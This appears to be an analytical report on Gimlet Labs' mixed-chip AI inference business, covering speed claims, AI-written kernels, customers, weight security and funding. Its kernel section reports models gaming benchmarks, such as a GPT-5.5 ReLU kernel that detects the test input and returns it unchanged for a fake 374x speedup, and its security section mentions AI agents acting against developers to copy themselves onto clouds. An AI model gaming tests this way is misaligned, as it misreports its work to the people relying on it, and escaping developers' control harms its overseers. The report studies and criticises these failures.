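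A good combination of Cerebras chips and GPUs could plausibly reach the lower end of the range, three times the speed of a conventional GPU system using the same power. In May, Cerebras chips ran a trillion-parameter model several times faster than GPU clouds did, and adding GPUs for prefill greatly improved the chips' output per megawatt on a smaller model. A factor of 10 is also possible, particularly against GPUs tuned for throughput, but those would be the wrong baseline for a customer who wants speed.

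A test on GPUs alone shows how much the baseline matters. NVIDIA's *Agentic Coding Throughput Stack* describes 24 GPUs serving Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, with inputs of about 200,000 tokens. Better routing, EAGLE-3 drafts, separating prefill from decode, and moving unused caches to other memory together tripled the output per GPU and made each user's answers faster. Gimlet could therefore reach a threefold gain without a second kind of chip if it compared its system with GPUs that lacked these features.

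The promise of equal cost has the least support. Both the Corsair study and the September claims hold energy or power constant, and neither includes the purchase price of the extra chips. Xiaomi charged customers three times as much per token for its tenfold speed.

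## Can AI write the low-level code that each chip needs?

Gimlet can move part of a model to another chip only if fast code for that chip exists. Engineers have usually written this code by hand, mostly for Nvidia's GPUs, and Gimlet wants AI to write it for other chips too. In 2026, AI agents guided by people beat some of the best hand-written code on Nvidia GPUs, but agents can do much worse on less familiar chips, where Gimlet needs them most. Gimlet's 2025 studies are weak evidence. Most of the gain in the first study disappeared when the company switched to a better version of the benchmark.

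### What a kernel is

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip. It splits the work among thousands of threads that run at the same time. The PyTorch framework normally calls a ready-made kernel for each operation, so most developers never write one.

Much of the possible speedup comes from fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel. For example, a PyTorch program can compute GELU, a function common in language models, in seven steps, each reading its input from memory and writing its result back. A fused kernel reads and writes only once. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote one that was 8.5 times as fast.

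A good kernel for one chip is rarely good for another, because chips differ in their memory, their special instructions and the languages they support. Engineers typically use CUDA for Nvidia's GPUs, HIP for AMD's, SYCL for Intel's and Metal for Apple's. Even a new generation of Nvidia GPUs can require a rewrite. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Ask, Don't Equip* that FlashAttention, a well-known kernel for the attention step, has needed a new version for each recent generation, and that such kernels take expert teams months.

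All this favors Nvidia. Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* points out that kernel experts for other platforms are rarer and have fewer tools. A chip that looks cheap for its rated performance can therefore be expensive per token if its software uses only a small part of its capacity. In early 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* roughly estimated that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars per year worldwide. Spending on AI chips has grown a lot since then, so the figure is probably much higher now.

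### How Gimlet generates kernels

Gimlet calls its system KForge. Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026), in *KForge*, describe a loop with two AI agents, one that writes kernels and one that studies their performance:

1. The first agent receives the PyTorch code and an example of a similar translation, and writes a kernel. It may also get an existing kernel for another chip, such as a CUDA version.
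2. The system compiles the kernel, runs it and compares its output with PyTorch's. The attempt can fail because the agent returned no code, or because the code doesn't compile, crashes or gives wrong results.
3. After a failure, the agent gets the error message and tries again.
4. Once the output is correct, the system times the kernel. The second agent reads detailed measurements of how it used the chip and recommends one change.
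5. The first agent rewrites the kernel, and the loop continues. The system keeps the fastest correct version.

On Apple computers, programs can't easily read those measurements, so Gimlet used a script that clicked through Apple's developer software and took screenshots for the agent.

AI models do much better when they can retry. In Gimlet's Apple study, OpenAI's o3 produced a working kernel about 60% of the time on the first try and 94% of the time within five tries. This process needs little supervision because a computer can check and time each attempt. But it optimizes for whatever the tests measure, so bad kernels score well when the tests are weak.

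### The two studies from 2025

Both studies used KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks from Stanford. Level 1 has single operations, Level 2 has short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has complete models, most of them small. The baselines were PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one by one, and torch.compile, PyTorch's tool for fusing them automatically.

| Chip | Benchmark version | Baseline | Average speedup |
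|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max (August 2025) | v0 | Eager mode | 1.87 |
| Apple M4 Max (later rerun) | v0.1 | Eager mode | 1.24 |
| Nvidia H100 (October 2025) | v0 | The faster of eager mode and torch.compile | about 1.8 |

The text of the Apple post also gives 1.22 for the rerun. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Gimlet's Natalie Serrino said the gain was 24–25%.

These averages describe the whole system rather than a typical AI-written kernel. If a kernel failed or was slower than PyTorch, Gimlet counted its speedup as 1, because a user could keep the original code. It also took the best result from eight models. In the first Apple test, GPT-5 alone gained about 20%, and taking the best of the eight results gained 31%. Adding CUDA examples and performance measurements raised the gain to 87%. The median speedup was only 1.35 times, and the average was 1.5 times without the kernels that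 appeared at least 10 times as fast.

The drop from 87% to 24% came with the new version of the benchmark. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that dozens of the original tasks took only microseconds on an H100, so the time to start a kernel could dominate the result. The lab made these tasks larger, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds each. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also fixed tasks whose steps cancelled each other out.

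Suppose starting a kernel takes 5 microseconds, and a task has four operations that take 5 microseconds each. Running each operation as a separate kernel takes 40 microseconds in total. A single fused kernel that does the same work takes 25, making it 1.6 times as fast. If each operation takes a millisecond instead, saving three starts makes the task only 0.4% faster. Fusion can still help large tasks by reducing memory traffic, but that requires a better kernel as well as fewer of them.

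The first Apple result is therefore weak evidence about large workloads. The time needed to start a kernel matters in real inference, since some kernels used in decode run for only two or three microseconds. But inference providers already work hard to reduce that time, and plain eager PyTorch doesn't represent their software well.

Gimlet Labs' *Benchmarking AI-generated CUDA kernels on an H100* used a stronger baseline but kept the old tasks. The average speedup was 2.3x on single operations and 1.4x on complete models. Gimlet found this surprising because PyTorch's single operations are already well optimized and complete models offer more operations to fuse. Startup overhead may explain much of the pattern. On the 124 tasks where torch.compile beat eager mode, the average speedup was 1.6x. The overall gain would fall from 80% to about 22% if it shrank as much on the v0.1 tasks as it did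 on Apple's chip.

### The dispute on Hacker News

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter who works on PyTorch criticized the Apple study, writing that such results are "almost impossible to verify" without seeing all the kernels and how Gimlet benchmarked them. The commenter thought the inputs were too small and the tolerance for errors too large, and objected to the lack of a comparison with torch.compile. In the commenter's experience, speedups of 18 or 100 times usually mean that something is wrong with the kernel or the timing.

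The developer also ran one of Gimlet's examples, an attention task with a claimed speedup of more than 18x, on an older Apple M1 Pro. The two versions took almost the same time.

The code in Gimlet's post supports the developer's doubts. The AI-written kernel fuses only an addition and a normalization, and leaves attention to PyTorch. For the inputs shown, attention computes about 2.1 billion scores, while the fused part handles 4.2 million numbers. Fusing such a small part of the work could hardly save 94% of the time. The new version also rearranges the data in memory before attention, which might have helped on the M4 Max. But a measurement error seems at least as likely an explanation.

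Another example in the post has a similar problem. Gimlet credits a 4.65x speedup on Mamba 2, a type of language model, mainly to fused kernels. But the code it printed never calls its Metal kernels, as noted in the code's comments. It does all the work with ordinary PyTorch functions. Rewriting the PyTorch code may have made it faster, but that would not make this an example of a faster Metal kernel. Scaling Intelligence Lab lists writing a kernel and never calling it among the common ways models cheat on the benchmark.

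Gimlet replied that skepticism was "the right default reaction" and agreed to provide the kernels and the benchmark suite. It said it had warmed up the chip and synchronized the timing properly, and that torch.compile did not yet support Apple's GPUs. The H100 post two months later included torch.compile, the benchmark code and two complete examples. This was an improvement, though two examples are far from the full set the developer asked for.

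### How a bad kernel passes the test

In the Apple study, Gimlet ran each kernel on 100 random inputs and accepted errors of up to about 1%, or 0.01 for numbers close to zero. This test can miss serious mistakes if the inputs are all alike.

Normalization is a good example. A kernel subtracts the average from each number and divides by the square root of the variance, which measures how spread out the numbers are. The safe method is to compute the average first and then the average squared distance from it. A shortcut handles the data only once:

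variance = average of the squares − square of the average

The two formulas are mathematically equal, but chips round numbers. With seven significant digits, roughly what a 32-bit number holds, the shortcut gives:

| Inputs | Average of squares | Square of average | Variance from the shortcut | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,001 and 10,003 | 100,040,000 | 100,040,000 | 0 | 1 |

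In the second row, rounding removes the difference entirely. Kernels add a small constant, often 0.00001, to avoid dividing by zero. With that value, the outputs are about −316 and 316 instead of −1 and 1. A test that draws all its inputs from around zero will not find this error, whether it uses five inputs or 100.

Zhang and colleagues found this shortcut in a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote, which passed the standard test with an error below 0.0001. When they tripled the inputs, the error rose to 0.236. Gimlet's attention example and one of its H100 examples use the same formula. The H100 kernel is fairly safe because an earlier step limits the numbers to between −1 and 1, but the attention kernel has no such limit.

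The H100 example also switches on TF32, a faster and less precise way for Nvidia GPUs to multiply matrices. Any PyTorch user can get the same speedup with one line of code, and the loss of accuracy is usually negligible. The setting affects the whole program, and Gimlet's script times the new kernel before checking its output. The original PyTorch version is therefore also using TF32 during the check, so the comparison can't measure how much accuracy TF32 loses.

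Some models write code that skips the computation. ReLU, another common function, replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a version that checks for the exact dimensions of the test input and returns that input unchanged. It passed because all the test numbers were positive, and it scored a 374x speedup.

### Where AI-written kernels stand in 2026

Better tests have lowered the scores. Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the baseline and added inputs that were larger, smaller or negative. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, and the six other models did worse. With 16-bit numbers, which are more typical of inference, GPT-5.5 reached a speedup of 1.63 on short sequences of operations, though only against PyTorch's eager mode.

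Each model in that study had to write its kernels without feedback, so the results understate what agents can do. KernelAgent, a system from the PyTorch team that tests and revises its kernels, produced correct ones for all 250 KernelBench tasks. Its kernels for single operations ran on average 1.56 times as fast as the code torch.compile generates.

AI agents' best results are now on kernels that experts have spent months optimizing. In November 2026, Oliaro and colleagues reported attention kernels 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell. On a set of production tasks, the kernels were 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. People wrote none of the code, but they sent 162 messages, mostly short questions such as whether a claimed limit was real. An agent without this guidance had stalled at half the speed of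 FlashAttention-3. Fully autonomous agents can also work, and Oliaro and colleagues cite AVO, which tried more than 500 approaches in seven days and beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5%. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that wrote fast kernels for the B200 without any hand-written CUDA, using about 1.9 billion tokens.

Results are weaker on other chips. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models and agents on the same 110 operations across six hardware platforms. One specialized agent, AutoKernel, solved 87% on Nvidia but only 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese company. Specialized agents used about 5 million tokens per solved operation, and even on Nvidia, the correct kernels from most methods were slower on average than existing ones. Chipmakers are trying to close the gap. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that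 AMD researchers have published more than 62,000 tested HIP kernels as training data for models.

In Gimlet's newer results, from June 2026, Sereda and colleagues replaced three kernels in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference software, and increased the total output of a 20-billion-parameter model on a B200 by 2.12%. They tested both the original and modified software with automatic selection of the fastest kernels turned off, because it made the timings vary. A customer would probably leave it on, so the gain in practice could differ.

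On an Intel Arc B580, a graphics card for PCs, the average speedup over the better PyTorch mode was 5.13x across 37 tasks. Part of that came from multiplying matrices in 16-bit precision, a kind of change that KForge can forbid but allowed here. Still, the contrast with the B200 makes sense, because AI has far more to improve where few people have optimized the software.

That should help Gimlet use GPUs that others neglect. But the KForge paper lists support only for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel. Gimlet's fastest systems depend on chips from Cerebras or d-Matrix, so it may have to rely on those companies for the kernels.

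## Who are the frontier lab and the hyperscaler, and do they pay?

OpenAI is the only named frontier lab reported to have given Gimlet work, and the only reported job is tuning models for less familiar chips. It is the likeliest candidate for the unnamed lab in the March announcement, but it reportedly still wasn't paying Gimlet in September 2026. There is much less evidence about the hyperscaler, and none of it identifies the company or shows that it pays.

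### What "customer" can mean

Gimlet Labs wrote in its March release that it had "added" the two companies "as customers", but gave no amount, start date or contract length. In its blog post, it described the proprietary frontier models as "on our infrastructure", which suggests that they ran on machines the company managed. The post does not name the models' owner, which could be either the lab or the hyperscaler, since the largest cloud companies also train models.

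A company could call any of these arrangements a customer relationship:

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | Does it pay? | Who holds the model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | A test of its model on a small mixed system | Often not | Gimlet, if the test runs on its machines |
| Engineering help | Faster code for chips it already has | Usually a fee | The customer |
| Installed software | Gimlet's software in its own data center | Yes | The customer |
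| Contract for future capacity | A promise of computing power | Perhaps not before delivery | The customer, until the service starts |
| Cloud service | Tokens from Gimlet's data centers | Yes | Gimlet |

Large customers may spend a long time in the upper rows. A former Intel executive who now works at Gimlet told Sekar and Lyons that the company first simulates a customer's workload and recommends a mix of hardware, then designs the smallest data center unit that it could repeat at scale. According to the executive, some of the largest customers ask Gimlet to take on the data center and the capital spending so they can see how a particular combination of chips works for them. Gimlet could then be spending money on a customer well before it earns any from them.

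### The evidence on OpenAI

One connection between Gimlet and OpenAI is Sachin Katti, who co-wrote Gimlet's July 2025 paper while at Intel and Stanford. By January 2026, he was speaking for OpenAI about its computing strategy.

OpenAI was by then buying a second kind of chip on a very large scale. It made a multibillion-dollar commitment to Cerebras on December 24, 2025, according to securities filings cited in Weinberg's *Cerebras' Plum OpenAI Deal Is a Double-Edged Sword*. On January 14, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity in stages through 2028. Katti said in the announcement that OpenAI wanted a portfolio that "matches the right systems to the right workloads", which is close to the argument of the paper he had written with Gimlet's founders. The Information later reported that OpenAI planned to spend more than $20 billion on Cerebras chips and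 would receive an equity stake.

OpenAI needed new kernels for the Cerebras chips, which gave it a practical reason to want Gimlet's help. Someone at OpenAI also already knew Gimlet's founders and their method. But no public evidence shows that Katti helped bring Gimlet in, and a lab with such a large order would have needed this kind of work whoever it employed.

Later in 2026, in the week that Cerebras was expected to go public, The Information reported in *The Startup Helping OpenAI Optimize Its AI For Cerebras Chips* that OpenAI "has hired" Gimlet to help with that optimization. The article attributes this to Asgar, who "has told people" so. It also says that OpenAI uses Cerebras chips to run Codex-Spark, a faster version of its coding tool, but does not say outright that Gimlet worked on it.

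According to a second-hand summary of The Information's September newsletter on the Series B, Gimlet told investors that OpenAI could spend more than $100 million a year with it, while OpenAI said that it was not yet a paying customer. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI's statement is the better evidence about payment, because OpenAI knows which suppliers it pays and Gimlet was raising money. OpenAI may have had a reason to play down the relationship, such as a negotiation over price, but it is unlikely to have misstated whether it was paying.

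The two statements don't contradict each other, because "could spend" describes a hope or a negotiation. The amount is plausible for a company with OpenAI's budget. If OpenAI spread $20 billion on Cerebras chips evenly over three years, $100 million would be 1.5% of each year's spending, so Gimlet would justify its fee by getting 1.5% more output from those chips. For Gimlet, $100 million would be more than its reported eight-figure revenue at launch.

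Spending of $100 million a year by OpenAI would still account for little of the "billions" in contracted revenue that Gimlet announced in September, since it would take twenty years to reach $2 billion. Either other customers signed most of those contracts, or OpenAI was discussing something much larger than the figure in the summary.

Lagonsin reports that Gimlet and Cerebras disclosed in October that they had been working together with customers for several quarters, and that a combined system was already serving tokens in private deployments. That would put the start of the work around the beginning of 2026 or earlier, close to OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras. The timing fits OpenAI being a customer, but the companies named no customer, and the deployments may have been free trials.

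### Is OpenAI the lab from March?

Most people would list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the top three frontier labs, though Gimlet did not say how it ranked them. If the March customer was Anthropic or Google, the March and September accounts don't conflict. Gimlet would have won that lab as a customer by March and still been trying to turn OpenAI into a paying customer in September.

Some of Gimlet's later wording fits this explanation. In their September post, Asgar and colleagues wrote that they were working with "frontier labs", plural. Asgar also told Bloomberg that Gimlet's customers included AI labs and financial firms but declined to name them, according to Z Potentials' *AI算力调度公司Gimlet Labs获3亿美元投资，估值已达30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. But "working with" is even looser than "customer", and the lead investor still counted only one lab when Raghuram and colleagues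 wrote on the same day that Gimlet had "both a frontier lab and a hyperscaler as customers".

Alternatively, the lab may have been OpenAI, and Gimlet may have used "customer" in one of the looser senses. OpenAI is the only lab that any report connects with Gimlet by name. It had just ordered a huge number of the chips that Gimlet wants to combine with GPUs, and one of its executives had helped develop Gimlet's approach. The former Intel executive described Gimlet's largest customers as companies that already have deals with chipmakers and want someone else to make the hardware work. That description fits OpenAI well, although it would fit other labs too.

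OpenAI could have "hired" Gimlet without paying it. Gimlet may have worked for free to win a larger contract, or the first bill may not have been due. Cerebras could also have covered the cost, since it had good reason to want its largest orders to succeed. The first and last of these explanations are speculation.

The remark about running proprietary models on Gimlet's own infrastructure is harder to reconcile with OpenAI being the March lab, because optimizing code for OpenAI's Cerebras chips would not require that. If it was OpenAI, either OpenAI also tested a model on Gimlet's machines, the remark referred to somebody else's model, or Gimlet was counting its software as "infrastructure" wherever it ran. A trial seems the most natural of these, because it would explain how Gimlet could report large speedups on frontier models in March and still have no payments from OpenAI six months later.

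It seems somewhat more likely that the lab is OpenAI and does not pay than that it is a different lab, but the evidence is too weak to be confident. The statements from September do not settle it. Gimlet Labs' press release that month only repeats the claim it announced in March and adds nothing about either customer since. Andreessen Horowitz's posts carry a standard notice that the firm has not independently verified information from the companies it invests in. As a board member, Raghuram has probably seen more than the public has, but he would also have little reason to correct a generous use of the word "customer".

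An unpaid trial with OpenAI would still be some evidence that the system could work, since engineers at a frontier lab are busy and would be unlikely to spend much time on it otherwise. But the trial would not show that the speedup is large enough to pay for.

OpenAI may never need much computing power from Gimlet either. In *Cerebras to supply AI systems to cloud computing startup Gimlet Labs* (Cherney, 2026), Asgar describes the intended buyers of Gimlet's own Cerebras capacity as companies and startups that build their entire products around AI. The planned capacity is about 100 megawatts, and OpenAI has arranged to get 7.5 times as much directly from Cerebras. Gimlet would more plausibly sell OpenAI the software that connects Cerebras chips with GPUs, or more engineering work.

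### The hyperscaler

The Information's reports connect OpenAI with Gimlet, but no published report similarly connects a particular hyperscaler. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the top three by cloud revenue. But Raghuram and colleagues count five U.S. hyperscalers, and a ranking by data center spending could put a company such as Meta in the top three.

Microsoft's venture capital fund, M12, invested in Gimlet in September. The investment makes it only a little more likely that Microsoft is the hyperscaler customer. Corporate funds often back suppliers that the parent company already uses, but they also invest to make money and to follow technologies that the parent might want later. M12 was one of many investors in the round, and it joined more than five months after Gimlet announced the hyperscaler.

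The rest of the investor list shows that this kind of inference is weak. The trading firms Hudson River Trading and XTX Markets are on it, and one or both may well be customers, since Asgar says that Gimlet has customers in financial services. But the list also includes Arm and Samsung Ventures, and Arm and Samsung are more obviously suppliers of chip technology than buyers of tokens.

Gimlet's list of supported chips, another small clue to the hyperscaler's identity, includes none of the AI chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google design. Google runs much of its AI on its own chips, so it seems to have less use for Gimlet than the other two. But all three also operate many Nvidia GPUs, and any of them could have tried Gimlet's software on a small part of its fleet.

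A hyperscaler might use Gimlet to run its own models faster, resell Gimlet's service to its cloud customers, or let Gimlet build and finance a mixed-chip system that the hyperscaler doesn't want on its own books. The executive told Sekar and Lyons that thinner margins were pushing some large customers to outsource such investments. These arrangements would differ enormously in size, and the March wording fits all of them.

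Signed contracts would not show that the customers are paying. A company generally records revenue as it delivers a service, so a large contract for a data center that does not exist yet may produce no revenue. Gimlet has not disclosed how much of its contracted revenue it has recorded, according to Channel Insider's *Gimlet Labs Secures $300M to Scale AI Infrastructure Capacity*.

### Why a lab hesitates to hand over its weights

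A model's weights are a large file. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a 10 Gbps link in about 13 minutes. Whoever copies the file can run the model without the developer's permission, study it, or train away its safety restrictions, and the developer can't take the copy back.

An outside provider adds more people and machines that could leak the file. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, and gave only 19 a medal. The rating covers much more than security, and it excludes services that sell tokens, which is part of Gimlet's business. But security is prominent in the review, which quotes a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity". Sutskever worried that AI agents acting against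 their developers' wishes would take over such a cloud to run more copies of themselves, so a lab has to consider attacks by models as well as by thieves.

Mixing chips changes how much of the model is exposed, depending on where the operator splits it:

- With prefill and decode on different chips, both groups need a complete copy of the weights.
- With attention and the feed-forward part on different chips, each group holds only its own share. In Llama 3 70B, the feed-forward share is about 80%.
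- With only the draft model on the second chip, as in the Corsair study, the large model's weights stay on the GPUs.

Each additional type of chip also has its own drivers and firmware, which the lab's security team would have to examine. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, helps only if every chip that handles the weights supports it.

A careful lab would probably insist on machines that no other customer uses, encryption keys that it controls, and a record of everyone who gets access. It would also want a strict limit on outgoing data, which is practical because text files are so small. A site that generates a million tokens per second sends out roughly 4 MB of text per second. Copying a 1 TB model at that rate would take almost three days, and a monitoring system would have a fair chance of detecting the theft, particularly if it displaced normal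 traffic.

Even if nobody stole a model's weights, Gimlet's engineers could see how many layers and experts the model has and how they fit together, because Gimlet's compiler works from the model's code. Labs keep such details secret from one another, and Gimlet says it works with more than one lab.

Installing the software in the lab's own data center avoids much of the risk. Channel Insider points out that these customers can keep their workloads within their own systems. The lab would still have to inspect Gimlet's code and each update, because the software handles the weights while the model runs.

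The kind of engineering help OpenAI reportedly got can expose even less. A kernel's speed depends mainly on the size of the matrices and the number format, so Gimlet could do most of the tuning with random numbers instead of the real weights and leave the final accuracy checks to OpenAI. For a trial on Gimlet's machines, a lab could send an older model whose loss would do less harm. "Proprietary" in Gimlet's post means only that the developer has not published the weights, so the models could have been on sale to the public for months.

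## Why did a software company start building data centers?

Gimlet began with software that splits AI models across chips, then found that almost nobody had a building where different chips could run side by side. It also wanted customers who own no hardware, and serving them put it in a business that needs far more money. The 100 megawatts of Cerebras systems in its September 2026 deal probably cost between $1.5 billion and $3 billion. Gimlet has raised $392 million in total, so somebody else will have to pay for most of the hardware. Gimlet and Cerebras have not announced who.

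### Two ways to sell

Customers can send requests to Gimlet's cloud and pay for the tokens without renting a particular machine. Gimlet can also install and manage its software on machines in a customer's data center.

Asgar told Cerebral Valley that frontier labs and other cloud companies mostly want the software on hardware they control. Startups that build their products around AI are in the "just give me an API" camp, and want to call a model over the internet without thinking about chips. The former Intel executive at Gimlet described a similar split to Sekar and Lyons, and added "sovereign" clouds, which countries support to depend less on foreign suppliers. Sovereign clouds often buy several kinds of chip as a precaution, but then lack the engineers to write code for each.

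The executive described the two businesses as complementary because "one can fund the CapEx investment of the other". Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. At Gimlet's known size, software fees could pay for only a small part of it. Its revenue at launch was below $100 million, which would cover at most 7% of the cost of the Cerebras hardware even if all of it were profit.

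Running a cloud also brings Gimlet costs that a software company avoids. According to the executive, hardware amortization, which spreads the purchase price of machines over their useful life, is usually about 70% of a neocloud's annual costs. A 20% discount on hardware would therefore cut total costs by about 14%. But costs stay nearly the same when machines are idle, so a cloud that sells three quarters of its capacity pays about a third more per token sold than it would at full capacity.

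Gimlet says it can shop around for chips and charge extra for speed. The executive said that most neoclouds gave a chip vendor a significant share of their equity in return for support, which makes it hard for them to buy from that vendor's competitors. If so, Gimlet has a bargaining advantage, though it could lose it if a chipmaker finances its machines.

### What different chips need from a building

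In a Bloomberg interview that Z Potentials recounts in Chinese, Asgar said selling its software led Gimlet into data centers. When the company started to deploy the software, he said, most customers didn't know how to set up a data center for several kinds of chip, because nobody builds them that way. Gimlet now helps customers set up data centers and is also building its own.

This explains why Gimlet's engineers had to learn about pipes and power, but Gimlet could still have sold designs to customers and left the rest to them. The more likely reason it needed its own capacity is the startups that want an API, which have no data center to install anything in.

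Cooling is a good example of the engineering problem. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) compares the CS-3, Cerebras's previous system, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The last row of the table follows from the heat capacity of water.

| | Cerebras CS-3 | Nvidia NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the incoming water | about 21°C | up to 45°C |
| Flow per kilowatt of heat | about 4 liters a minute | about 1.5 liters a minute |
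| How much the water warms up | about 3.6°C | about 9.6°C |

A CS-3 turns about 25 kilowatts into heat on one piece of silicon 21.5 centimeters across, so it needs a lot of cool water. Operators can cool water to 45°C with outside air for much of the year, but cooling it to 21°C often takes chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Cerebras's site in Oklahoma has a chiller plant that can remove about 21 megawatts of heat.

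Chillers might use one kilowatt of electricity for every five kilowatts of heat they remove. At that rate, a site with 50 megawatts of GPUs and 50 megawatts of CS-3s would need 20 megawatts for chillers if all the machines shared one supply of cold water. If the GPUs had a separate warm supply that needed no chillers, the site would need only 10. The second supply would save a tenth of the power the chips use, but it would need its own pipes and pumps and would limit how far the operator could later change the proportion of GPUs to CS-3s. Gimlet sells performance per watt, so a fair test of its cloud would have to count the power used by the chillers as well as the chips.

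The electrical supply has to match the machines too. In August, Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, which has three wafers per rack and uses twice the power per wafer. If that means twice the CS-3's 25 kilowatts, a CS-4 rack needs about 150 kilowatts, and a hall wired for 25-kilowatt racks could not run one without electrical upgrades.

The reason to put the different chips in one building is network delay. Signals in optical fiber take about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so if the GPUs were 10 kilometers from the Cerebras systems, each message would take at least 50 microseconds. That delay hardly matters when prefill and decode run on different chips, since the cache crosses only once per request. But splitting attention from the feed-forward part of Llama 3 70B takes 160 messages per token, which would add 8 milliseconds and limit each user to 125 tokens per second. Natalie Serrino told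 Sekar and Lyons that Gimlet therefore connects racks of different chips directly instead of giving each kind its own data center.

Bandwidth between the systems can also be limited. The CS-3's wafer can exchange only 150 GB per second with other hardware, which Xie and colleagues call the weakest part of the design. Receiving the 10.7 GB cache for a 32,768-token input of Llama 3 70B would take at least 71 milliseconds. The CS-4 doubles the bandwidth per wafer, halving that time. It also supports a standard form of RDMA over Ethernet, which Gimlet's 2025 design uses to move data between machines.

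The CS-4 may make mixed data centers easier to build in other ways. Xie and colleagues expected it to need only 1.5 to 1.7 liters of water a minute per kilowatt, close to Nvidia's figure. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Cherney that the Gimlet deal confirmed how easy his systems are to install alongside other companies' hardware. Three weeks earlier, Raghuram and colleagues had cited the mismatch between Cerebras and Nvidia cooling to explain why Gimlet's work is hard. Both can be right if the CS-4 fixes many of the CS-3's problems. But Gimlet's knowledge of plumbing would then be worth less, because competitors could more easily build mixed data centers too.

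Gimlet is going further into hardware anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs nabs $300M for its disaggregated inference platform* (2026) reports that the company is developing an inference server that has no motherboard and can work outside data centers. That is a lot of work for a company that had about 30 employees in March. Asgar told Cerebral Valley at the time that Gimlet's main risk was execution, and that he welcomed this because the company could control it. Gimlet has less control over whether lenders will finance its machines.

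### The $300 million round

On September 4, 2026, Gimlet announced a $300 million Series B led by Andreessen Horowitz, at a valuation of $3 billion. Sapphire Ventures joined as a major new investor. Other new backers included chip designer Arm, Samsung Ventures and Microsoft's fund M12, and all five Series A investors took part again. With the earlier $80 million and $12 million, this brought Gimlet's total funding to $392 million. The company planned to spend the money on cloud operations and hiring.

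Asgar said in the Bloomberg interview that the round came together quickly because several investors had sent unsolicited offers. He also said Gimlet was working with Arm to make its software run on Arm's chip technologies. Arm therefore has a commercial reason to support Gimlet beyond any return on its investment.

The Information reported that the deal had three tranches. The $3 billion valuation is about 16 times PitchBook's last valuation of about $190 million, but the share price rose by less because the $3 billion presumably includes the $300 million of new money. That would make the existing shares worth $2.7 billion. If PitchBook's figure included the Series A money, the share price rose about 14-fold between the two rounds. If it didn't, the company was worth about $270 million after the Series A, and the share price rose about tenfold. The rise since March was smaller still if PitchBook's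 figure was older than the Series A.

A tranche is one part of a funding round, with its own date, price or conditions. Some investors pay a later tranche only if the company reaches a goal. In other rounds, later investors pay a higher price than early ones as demand grows. The company can then announce the total amount with the valuation from the last, most expensive tranche.

The following example uses invented prices. A company has 96 million shares and sells new ones in three tranches:

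| Tranche | Money raised | Price per share | New shares | Company's value at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $5.00 | 10 million | $530 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $12.50 | 8 million | $1.4 billion |
| 3 | $150 million | $25.00 | 6 million | $3 billion |

The new investors paid $300 million for 24 million of the company's 120 million shares, or 20%, at an average price of $12.50. At that price the company would be worth $1.5 billion. But it can truthfully announce that it raised $300 million and is worth $3 billion, and a reader would conclude that the new investors got 10%.

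Gimlet's tranches may have been much closer in price, or even priced the same. But a valuation from a round with several tranches is weaker evidence of what investors as a group thought the company was worth, particularly if the last tranche was small.

### "Billions" in contracts

Asgar and colleagues supported the new valuation with three measures of growth. Gimlet did not define them, but they have usual meanings in the industry:

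| Measure | Usual meaning | Gimlet's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue | What customers have agreed to pay over the whole life of their contracts | "billions" added since March |
| Data center pipeline | Sites that a company is considering, negotiating or developing | "gigawatts" added since March |
| Managed capacity | The power of the systems that a company runs, whoever owns them | "quickly scaling to hundreds of megawatts" |

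The claim about managed capacity describes Gimlet's future, so it could be true even if the company runs only a few megawatts today. The pipeline is even further from operation. Channel Insider notes that Gimlet has not disclosed how much of it is under development, and a developer can include a site in its pipeline long before securing a power connection or the money to build.

Contracted revenue is the strongest of the three because it requires a customer's signature. But a five-year contract for $400 million a year would add the full $2 billion to the total on the day the customer signed. Gimlet attributes the billions to its cloud in its press release, so the company probably has to get machines running before it can collect most of the money.

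The $2 billion is plausible for the capacity Gimlet is planning. OpenAI's reported commitment of more than $20 billion to Cerebras works out to at least $27 million per megawatt if it covers the 750 megawatts the two companies announced. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 75 megawatts. One or two large customers could therefore account for all of Gimlet's total, and losing one could remove most of it.

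Gimlet has not published the terms that determine how firm its contracts are. In a "take-or-pay" contract, the customer pays for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. Other contracts let the customer leave if the supplier misses a deadline, or only reserve capacity at an agreed price. These differences matter a great deal to a lender.

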